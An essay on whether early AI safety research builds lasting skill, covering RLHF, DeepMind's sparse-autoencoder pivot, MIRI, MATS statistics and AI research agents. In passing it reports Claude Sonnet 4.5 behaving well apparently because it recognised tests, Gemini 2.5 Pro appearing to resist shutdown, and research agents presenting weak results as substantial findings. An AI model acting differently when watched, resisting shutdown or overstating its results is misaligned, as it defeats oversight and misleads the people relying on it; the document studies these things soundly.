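In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind, two AI companies, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Many goals are hard to write down as a score that an AI system can maximise. The researchers instead showed a person pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score R that predicted the person's choices:

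P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the clips score 2 and 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. The system then trained to get high scores. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

OpenAI researchers applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models in 2019 and to writing summaries in 2020. In 2022 the company used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

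Later work mostly reused a finding. Other companies copied the method from the published papers without employing the people who invented it. Skill may have helped too, because Christiano co-wrote all four papers and Leike co-wrote the first and last. They presumably knew what tends to go wrong with a reward model, which may have sped up the later projects. But the 2022 paper had 18 other authors, none of whom had been an author in 2017, and they evidently learned what they needed.

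The case also provides little evidence about misdirected research, because the 2017 work produced a method that people wanted. The work's direct value for safety is disputed because the method made chatbots much more useful and so may have sped up AI development.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a better test, because it lost confidence in its main technique, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and moved to other problems. The team worked on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain the computations inside a neural network. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, that people can't read directly. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features". Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can understand, such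 as a city or a grammatical error.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported a test of whether SAEs helped with the practical task of detecting users who ask a model for something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of them disguised with known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts that included tricks absent from the training data. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a standard classifier that takes a weighted sum of the raw activations.

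The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. SAEs did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. The team set aside its basic research on SAEs but kept them as a tool.

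*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match SAEs, including at spotting faults in a dataset. Two members of the DeepMind team co-wrote the paper.

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained the team's new approach. The team gave up the aim of reverse-engineering whole networks and recommended working on safety problems where researchers can measure their progress with a task on today's models. They wrote that the skills, tools and tastes of interpretability researchers "transfer well" to these problems. Six of the eight authors, as listed in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, had also signed the negative results in March, so largely the same people were assessing their own skill.

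They say they kept:

- the ability to work with a model's activations;
- experience of testing competing explanations when nobody knows the right answer;
- a habit of investigating one odd behaviour in depth;
- tools, including SAEs, for finding things in a model that nobody thought to look for.

Their favourite example comes from another company, Anthropic. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model showed no misbehaviour in safety tests, apparently because it could tell it was being tested. Anthropic's interpretability researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt suggesting a test and on one suggesting a real user. When they subtracted this difference from its activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

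Nanda and his co-authors say that SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction, despite years of work on them. They count the project as a success for interpretability researchers because it relied on those researchers' practice with activations. A second example, from their own team, did not need even that practice. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down, they read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. Once they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied. A careful experimental psychologist with no interpretability training might have done the same.

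The skill that survived therefore seems fairly general, and expertise in SAEs mattered less, though it kept some value. On 19 December, a few weeks after the pragmatic agenda appeared, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page describes as a suite of SAEs and related tools for other researchers. Much of that work must have been under way before the agenda appeared.

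### How much the team learned, and when

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said of the first half of 2024, "I honestly don't think I learned that much". His team had been improving how accurately sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed a model's activations for a given number of features, but didn't know how accurate they had to be to be useful. He said progress sped up once the team asked what SAEs could do on concrete tasks.

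Later evidence suggests that the old measure was a poor guide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, describes a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A researcher could therefore practise for months and raise the first number while barely affecting the second. Similarly, the grant applicants in Yin and colleagues' model made no progress when they ignored their scores.

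Some researchers did learn from failure. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a retrospective on similar experiments, describes how promising results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) repeatedly misled the researchers, and how the advantage vanished whenever they tried hard to find a strong competing method. They say they learned the importance of strong baselines. That lesson should apply to almost any empirical project, but machine learning courses also teach it.

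All of this evidence is self-reported. A team announcing a change of direction has a reason to say that its skills carry over, since otherwise it would have to admit to starting from scratch. I would give more weight to what researchers say against themselves, such as Nanda's remark about 2024. Researchers who found that their skills didn't transfer may have left the field, and we'd be less likely to hear from them.

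### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, started work before anyone knew what kind of system advanced AI would be. In the 2010s its researchers studied mathematics that they expected any very capable reasoner to need. Their best-known result, logical induction (2016), is an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. It treats the probabilities as market prices and ensures that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

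A mathematician working on such a problem gets good feedback on whether a proof is correct but almost none on whether AI safety work will ever need the theorem. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and companies later built their language models without it.

MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, don't conclude that they were working on the wrong thing. The website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes the essay *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, which says that founders of AI companies were claiming in 2015 that nobody could solve alignment without AI systems to study, and that MIRI replied that there was already plenty to do. The essay accepts that the founders' claim made more sense then than it does now, when existing models offer enough puzzles to occupy researchers for decades. But it calls the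 present way of building AI a dead end for safety and says that different formal tools would be needed.

On that view, the mathematics was meant for a kind of AI that nobody built. That could be right, but it is hard to test, because the mathematics would look equally useless today if it had been a mistake. MIRI has been blunter about its later work, announcing in December 2020 that a research programme begun in 2017, which involved more programming, had largely failed. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

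Several people connected with MIRI later did well elsewhere. Christiano wrote a paper on probability and logic with Yudkowsky in 2013, four years before the work on human preferences. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, moved to an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Buck Shlegeris co-founded Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, and Evan Hubinger went to Anthropic, but both had joined MIRI after the main period of mathematical work. Scott Garrabrant, who also co-wrote the logical induction paper, later developed a new mathematical theory of time and causation. This is probably the clearest case of someone using the earlier skill, although the new work was also the closest to what he had done before.

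These careers don't show that doing the mathematics made anyone better at their later work. MIRI looked for unusually able mathematicians and programmers, who would probably also have succeeded after several years at a university or software company. MIRI may have mattered more as a place where such people met and decided to work on AI safety, which Ord would count as growth.

### What training programmes report

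Training programmes follow many more people than these histories do. The best documented is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, initially for 12 weeks. According to MATS, its first 446 fellows co-wrote more than 150 papers, about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded organisations or companies in the field. A report on the spring 2024 extension of the fellowship, which had 36 fellows, gives less favourable early results. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work.

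MATS received 123 responses to a survey of its alumni in late 2025 and could match 106 of them to recent cohorts. About 64% of these 106 people had published something since the programme, and a third had published at a leading conference. Among the 73 from the earlier cohorts, 77% had published, compared with 36% of the 33 from the two latest, who had had less time. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

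MATS also asked alumni how the programme had helped them:

| What alumni credited | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skill is the most common single answer, though MATS's commentary describes connections and credentials as dominant. Both descriptions are defensible, because the three answers about reputation and contacts together received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. Only about a quarter of respondents named skill. If a fellowship mainly makes able people visible to employers, its success is weak evidence of the value of practice.

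Mentors' ratings are closer to a measure of skill. MATS (2026) reports that in four successive cohorts, mentors' average rating of fellows was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Newcomers could still have been improving as the field grew, since mentors may have raised their standards as the quality of applicants rose. Showing that fellows learned would require rating each one on the same task at the start and end of the fellowship, as Feldon and his colleagues did with doctoral students' writing.

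People who applied to MATS more than once did better than first-time applicants, mainly at the early stages of selection. They may have improved between attempts, or those who expected to fail again may not have reapplied. MATS says that to tell which, it would need to track returning applicants by their earlier results.

None of these figures has a comparison group. If 80% of alumni work in AI safety, the programme's effect depends on how many would have done so anyway, and MATS chooses people who are already keen. The best available comparison would be with applicants who nearly got in, as in the study of scientists who narrowly missed a grant. The summer 2026 cohort had about 2,200 applicants, with 120 offers and 63 more people on a waiting list. If 80% of those with offers but only 60% of those on the waiting list were in the field two years later, a comparison of that size would detect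 the difference about four times in five. A 10-point gap would usually go undetected, so records from several cohorts or programmes would need to be pooled.

Even a clear result would show that the programme had changed careers, not that it had made people better at research. Public records also have gaps. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which traced more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, covers only those who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn.

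### How much experience the field has

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of 604 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work, such as policy. An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures grows by 21% a year. If the technical workforce had always grown at that rate, its total researcher-years would also grow by 21% a year and double about every 3.6 years (ln 2/ln 1.21).

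The early figures are unreliable, because the count assumes that each organisation has always been its present size. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, therefore has 30 safety researchers in every year since. A reader who was in the field in 2015 put the number that year at no more than 30 people, and the analyst agreed that the original figure of about 50 was too high. Fewer early researchers would mean faster growth and a shorter doubling time:

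| Basis | Growth per year | Doubling time of researcher-years | Researcher-years so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to the list of organisations | 21% | 3.6 years | about 3,200 |
| 300 people in 2022, 604 in 2025 | 26% | 3.0 years | about 2,600 |
| 30 people in 2015, 604 in 2025 | 35% | 2.3 years | about 2,000 |

The middle row probably overstates growth, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 count missed. Another reader suspects that the 2025 count is too low by 50–100%, since each new edition has raised the figures for past years. If the same proportion is missing every year, the omissions change the last column but not the doubling time.

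Safety research has no unit of output that stays the same from year to year, so nobody can check whether each doubling of cumulative output has cut the effort per result, as it did in aircraft factories.

The doubling time implies that researchers did only 5–15% of all technical AI safety work before the end of 2015. Even if that work taught them a great deal, their skill could matter to the whole field only if they passed it on or influenced what others worked on. Experienced people do seem to spend time on this. MATS alone has about 100 mentors in each cohort, or one for every six technical researchers in the 2025 count, though some of the mentors work on policy.

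### What concrete work gives that planning does not

Supporters of early research think it teaches things that people can't learn by waiting and planning. A comment under Ord's essay compares it to agile software development, in which programmers build something small, see what happens, then decide what to do next. The commenter thinks some deep knowledge of one topic helps people judge the rest, provided that they publish what they find and don't spend too long on something very narrow. The DeepMind team's history fits this advice fairly well. The team learned that SAEs were disappointing by trying to use them, which discussion in 2023 could not have established.

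The commenter also argues that a movement needs something to gather around, and that real research attracts people who want to do research, whereas talk about it attracts people who like to talk. Interpretability is a plausible example. Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, credits Chris Olah with one of the first attempts at a systematic programme for understanding the inside of neural networks, though Olah later co-founded Anthropic, so Amodei isn't a disinterested source. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda says in the interview that he thinks the most ambitious hopes for it are probably dead. If he is right, a goal that now looks out of reach still drew in hundreds of people, some of whom have moved on to other safety problems.

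The crowd may also have followed the wrong idea. Smith and his colleagues suspected that their field had put too much effort into SAEs, partly because so many people hoped the technique would transform everything else. A newcomer who joined in 2024 would have learned which SAE designs were fashionable and absorbed the assumption that better reconstruction meant progress. Nanda and his co-authors say that interpretability researchers, themselves included, have a strong bias towards elaborate methods, and that they used to believe looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. People who started later would not have had to unlearn that belief, so early experience may have had this disadvantage as well as the pivot penalty.

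Successful researchers disagree about how much feedback early research needs. Nanda's team tries to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working and drops it if not. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic group behind the work on test awareness, told the team that measurable tasks are useful for checking a finding at the end but not much help in reaching it. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's group has excellent judgement and early access to new models, so it is likely to come across something interesting. A commenter on the team's agenda goes further, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Even if that is true of great discoveries, it's a poor guide for beginners, who need to find out that an idea is wrong before they have built two years of habits on it.

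### Would ordinary machine learning have taught the same skills?

Someone who wanted to prepare for AI safety work in 2015 could have joined a mainstream machine learning laboratory instead of doing early safety research. She would have run many experiments on standard tests, each with a score, among colleagues who knew the tools. Her training would have included linear probes and simple baselines, the methods that beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

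When MATS scores applicants for its experimental projects, it counts their research skill in full if their experience matches the project directly, at 85% if it is in an adjacent area and at 60% if it is in a distant one. These weights are in effect MATS's judgement of how well experience transfers, and they concern today's projects, not research that turned out to be misdirected. Taken at face value, they mean that a year in an adjacent area prepares someone as well as a year of direct work if it builds skill about 18% faster, while a year in a distant area would have to build it 67% faster. If mainstream machine learning counts as adjacent, better feedback could easily make up the difference, especially when the alternative is a period like the DeepMind team's first half of 2024.

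Programming skill alone doesn't seem to be enough. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS, but not how mentors rated the people admitted. This may partly reflect selection, because people who got in with weak scores must have had other strengths, which can hide a real benefit of coding ability.

Mainstream training also has limits, because it rewards people for raising a score, whereas safety researchers often have to work out whether a score means anything, as Anthropic's researchers did when their model passed every test. Nobody in either kind of laboratory could have practised on that problem in 2015, because no model was capable enough to create it. Nanda's team considers its experience with activations an advantage in this work, and mainstream laboratories had less reason to teach people to work with activations.

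Safety researchers already have an exercise that could help settle the question. In one experiment that Nanda and his co-authors describe, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked others who didn't know the goal to find it. The task has a correct answer, and organisers can repeat it with new models and time each attempt. Giving it to people with five years of interpretability research and to people with five years of ordinary machine learning would show which group was better prepared and how quickly the other caught up.

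## Does human research skill still pay off if AI systems do most of the research?

Research skill gained in 2026 pays off only while people still do work that uses it. AI could shorten that period by taking over research altogether, but well before then it could take over parts of the job and change which skills are worth having. If AI systems write all the code two years from now but people go on choosing the problems for ten, a researcher who spends this year learning to program has two years to benefit, while a colleague who learns to choose problems has ten. In the worked model of research timing, cutting the period from ten years to two removed about two thirds of the value of a year's practice.

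### What AI does inside the companies

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers now rely heavily on agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

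People still steer much of the research that AI agents do. In OpenAI's data, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The figure doesn't measure how much skill the interventions took, since pointing an agent to the right file presumably counts the same as noticing that an experiment can't answer the question. People also set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what the agents write.

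OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. If OpenAI meets that target, AI would compete with researchers' judgement within about 18 months, but company targets are weak evidence of when such systems will arrive.

At Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code became the constraint as the company's Claude models wrote more of it. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

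1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Take an invented project that needs 80 hours of building and running experiments and 20 hours of choosing and judging them. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours instead of 100. Now suppose a researcher can learn a skill that cuts the time for one part by a fifth:

| Skill | Share of project time saved without AI | Share saved with AI |
|---|---|---|
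| Building and running experiments | 16% | 6% |
| Choosing and judging | 4% | 14% |

Engineering skill is worth four times as much as judgement without AI. With AI, judgement is worth two and a half times as much as engineering skill, but only while AI can't speed up judging too.

### Experienced researchers against a cheap search

Whether experts' ideas still help is something Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, were able to test. They used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train small language models out of ten known faults, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, got a score, read what the other agents had found, and tried again. The score for each standard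 test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − starting score) / (best possible score − starting score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method scored zero if even one test did not improve.

For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had written about at least one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how well it worked. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

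Chen and his colleagues, two of whom have ties to Anthropic, do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. If human and AI ideas were equally good on average and varied equally, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four (roughly the number of human ideas per fault) by about 1.6 standard deviations. So the agents may have won by trying more things, without having better judgement.

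A funder may not care which it was, because the search is cheap. Running an agent's language model costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, plus the processors for the experiments, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

The team also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea, which the agents were told to try properly before moving on, with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The scores were similar. But when the team removed the agents' initial review of published research, the score on one fault fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this comparison used only one run of each kind. If this result holds up, the agents gained more from published research than from an expert's new suggestion. The human contribution would then be mostly the direct value of old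 findings, which anyone can use and which doesn't depend on any living researcher's skill.

People had chosen the ten faults and built tests that could score a method on each one automatically. Much safety research has no such tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research without them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone confident in a wrong answer. Human judgement would be most valuable in such research, though if they are right it might also be inadequate.

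### Two rejected papers

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, again running on Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and processors for running experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

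The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent.

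AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the authors later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, so lack of feedback was not the cause. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. A good doctoral student who heard the same objections would probably have changed the experiment.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, which may already do better.

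### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

If judgement becomes the scarce skill, newcomers will need some way to acquire it. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) worry that delegation will weaken newcomers' training. In what they call "vibe researching", a person sets the direction and judges the output, while AI agents search the literature, write code, run experiments and draft the text. They point out that until recently nobody could do the creative part of research without the mechanical part, and people widely believed that the mechanical part built the intuition the creative part needs. They present no data to support their argument.

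*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomised experiment in which Anthropic researchers studied programmers using a conversational AI assistant. The researchers concluded that using it "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities", and that it did not make the programmers significantly faster on average. Because the assistant was assigned at random, the result can't be due to weaker programmers choosing it more often. Anthropic sells such an assistant, so it had no commercial reason to look for this finding.

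AI might do some of the same harm to research skill as to programming skill, because finding a fault in an experiment is a lot like finding one in someone else's code. The two fields also differ, so the loss could be larger or smaller in research. But AI may let a student attempt far more projects. If it makes her four times as fast, she learns more in total as long as each project teaches her more than a quarter of what it did before. If it makes her no faster, as in the programming experiment, she learns less in total whenever each project teaches her less.

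Researchers may not notice that they are learning less. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who write programs and found that the less experienced ones were more likely to feel that AI had made them productive. The best predictor of feeling productive was the number of lines of AI-written code a person usually accepted at once. The survey did not measure learning or code quality, but it suggests that some scientists judge AI tools by how much code they produce.

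Delegation may also reduce contact between colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This removed a bottleneck, as OpenAI says, but it may also have removed a way to learn. The doctoral students in the earlier study improved faster when postdocs joined their discussions, and office hours offer a similar chance to pick up an expert's habits. An AI assistant might teach those habits just as well if researchers ask it for explanations and not only for working code.

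In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Ord says that mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculation. Machines took that over, then most of algebra, and mathematicians moved on to other work. This history offers some reassurance, but the comparison is weaker for research agents, because a calculator's answers rarely need checking by someone who could have done the sum. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers drew conclusions that their evidence did not support, and a person who had never run an experiment might well have believed them.

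### Do AI systems learn by doing?

An AI agent's underlying model usually stays the same while it works, so the agent has to record what it learns from one experiment in notes that it can read before the next. If agents improved with practice as aircraft factories did, human experience would lose its value sooner.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, built a system that keeps such notes after each experiment. Each note records what happened and a lesson, which covers when the finding applies, what the experiment showed, and whether the idea deserves more work. Before a resource-intensive experiment, the system looks up relevant lessons. If they don't settle whether to go ahead, it runs a pilot of at most two minutes.

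On 25 machine learning topics, with an AI grader, the system scored 0.674 out of 1, compared with 0.596 for the best rival. Taking away parts of it lowered the score:

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.674 |
| Records kept, but no written lessons | 0.649 |
| No pilot experiments | 0.565 |
| No stored experience | 0.506 |

The large drop in the last row may overstate the value of experience. Without its library, the system did worse than two of the three rivals, which have no such library. Removing the library probably disrupted parts of the system that depend on it, so some of the drop may not come from lost experience. The gain of 0.078 over the best rival may be a fairer guide to what the whole design adds.

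Neither figure shows whether an agent's tenth experiment takes less effort than its first. The library also starts empty for every topic, so the agent keeps no lessons from earlier topics. Wei and colleagues leave transfer between topics to later work, along with the risk that old lessons will mislead the agent on a new problem.

If agents could carry lessons from one problem to the next, they could share them faster than any laboratory can. A postdoc needs months beside a student to pass on her know-how, but thousands of agents can read one agent's notes at once. The work on training out faults hints at this advantage. When Chen and colleagues stopped their five agents from reading one another's results, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although this too compared only one run with sharing and one without.

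Developers can also improve the model itself through practice. During training, a system attempts a problem repeatedly, checks the answer, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever worked. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord thinks this process explains the recent leaps in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. Most skills can't be checked so easily. For example, a system would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one.

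Choosing research problems, unlike solving equations, gives slow, noisy feedback. This makes it hard for people to learn from the results of their own projects, and it would hamper an AI system too. On this argument, human skill at engineering should lose its value first and skill at choosing problems last. The gap might be short, because AI systems could make up for scarce feedback by pooling experience across many copies, using better simulations or learning more efficiently.

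### A starting point for later AI researchers

The forum post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, online by April 2025, argues that research that would take people decades is still worth starting, even if AI will soon do research quickly and cheaply. AI systems could finish what people had begun. If people had made no start, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. The post applies this especially to theoretical work on reasoning and decision-making, the kind that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did in the 2010s.

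This is mainly a claim about direct value, since an AI system can use a researcher's notes without the researcher. But the post also predicts that experienced researchers will write better instructions for the AI than novices, so skill would matter too.

Published work does seem to influence AI agents. When Chen and his colleagues' agents tried to stop models from agreeing with users, 98% of their methods took the same basic approach, which built on a 2023 paper. A commenter on the post warned that a flawed theory might entrench bad ideas in the AI's work. The agents did switch approaches on two other model faults when an alternative scored better. But a theory of decision-making has no score, so an agent would have no such signal to abandon a bad one.

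The same reply estimates that short timelines make theoretical work about ten times less valuable, because it takes time away from work on existing systems or on policy. It also suggests that theorists may like the argument because it justifies what they already do. Another commenter thinks AI companies will control most of the computing power, so an agenda that their leaders don't respect will never get any. Others answer that outside researchers can direct publicly available models themselves, which would make skill at directing AI worth having even for people far from the companies.

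The two rejected papers suggest that AI agents need more than a good starting point. The agents began with questions chosen by experts and proposed sensible directions, but they didn't change course when AI reviewers pointed out what was wrong. An experienced researcher in charge might have made them drop a weak design and start again, though Kirgis and colleagues did not test this. If agents do need that kind of supervision, notes from earlier projects can't fully replace skilled researchers during the handover to AI.

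Some projects would also take less effort if done later. A commenter on the post suggests putting off engineering-heavy work until AI makes engineering much easier. By the same reasoning, people should now do the parts that AI does badly, such as clarifying a vague problem or working out how to check a solution.

Studies of today's models may also stay useful after more capable models exist. Once AI agents can run many experiments, computing power may become scarcer than research labour. The agents would then have reason to experiment on small models that need little computing power and are no more capable than current ones. Those experiments could still use methods and test set-ups that people develop now.

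### Planning around an unknown date

Nobody knows how many years of use a researcher will get from a skill she learns today. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that planners should take seriously the whole range of plausible dates for transformative AI. His examples of work that takes years to produce benefits include finishing a doctorate, founding a research field and training promising students. He had thought it too late to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have an effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at only about one in five, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce benefits, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

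The discount on a long project depends heavily on when AI is forecast to match human experts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median date of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work. On that forecast, a five-year project begun in early 2026 would lose about half its value. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord accepts that the loss could be that large, but thinks it would be easily outweighed if the project would otherwise have ten times the impact of the alternatives.

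Skill differs from a book because a researcher can start using it at once. As a rough illustration, suppose the chance that transformative AI arrives is the same every year, and that the skill is useful until then, for up to ten years. The expected years of use are:

| Chance of transformative AI within five years | Skill ready now | Skill ready after a five-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
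| 1 in 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

With Ord's odds, waiting for the doctorate reduces the expected return by a fifth, or by half with even odds. Doctoral students who do useful research while they train lose less, because some of the return comes before they finish.

These figures treat every skill as lasting until the same date. Ord defines transformative AI as a system that could take over the world and would be doubling the pace of scientific progress. Programming skill could lose most of its value well before then, while judgement could keep its value for longer. The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios, AI makes companies of 100 people as productive as companies of 10,000 or more, while people keep control of the direction. Anthropic believes it is on that path. Each person who chooses the direction would then be responsible for at least a hundred times as much work, so a mistake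 in choosing problems would waste far more research than it does now.

Ord also thinks that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. This raises the value of direct work now, sometimes by more than the risk of arriving too late lowers the value of a long project. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks people who can achieve something soon should carry on with it, and those with a rare chance to build something over a decade should take it, so that the community covers the plausible dates for advanced AI.
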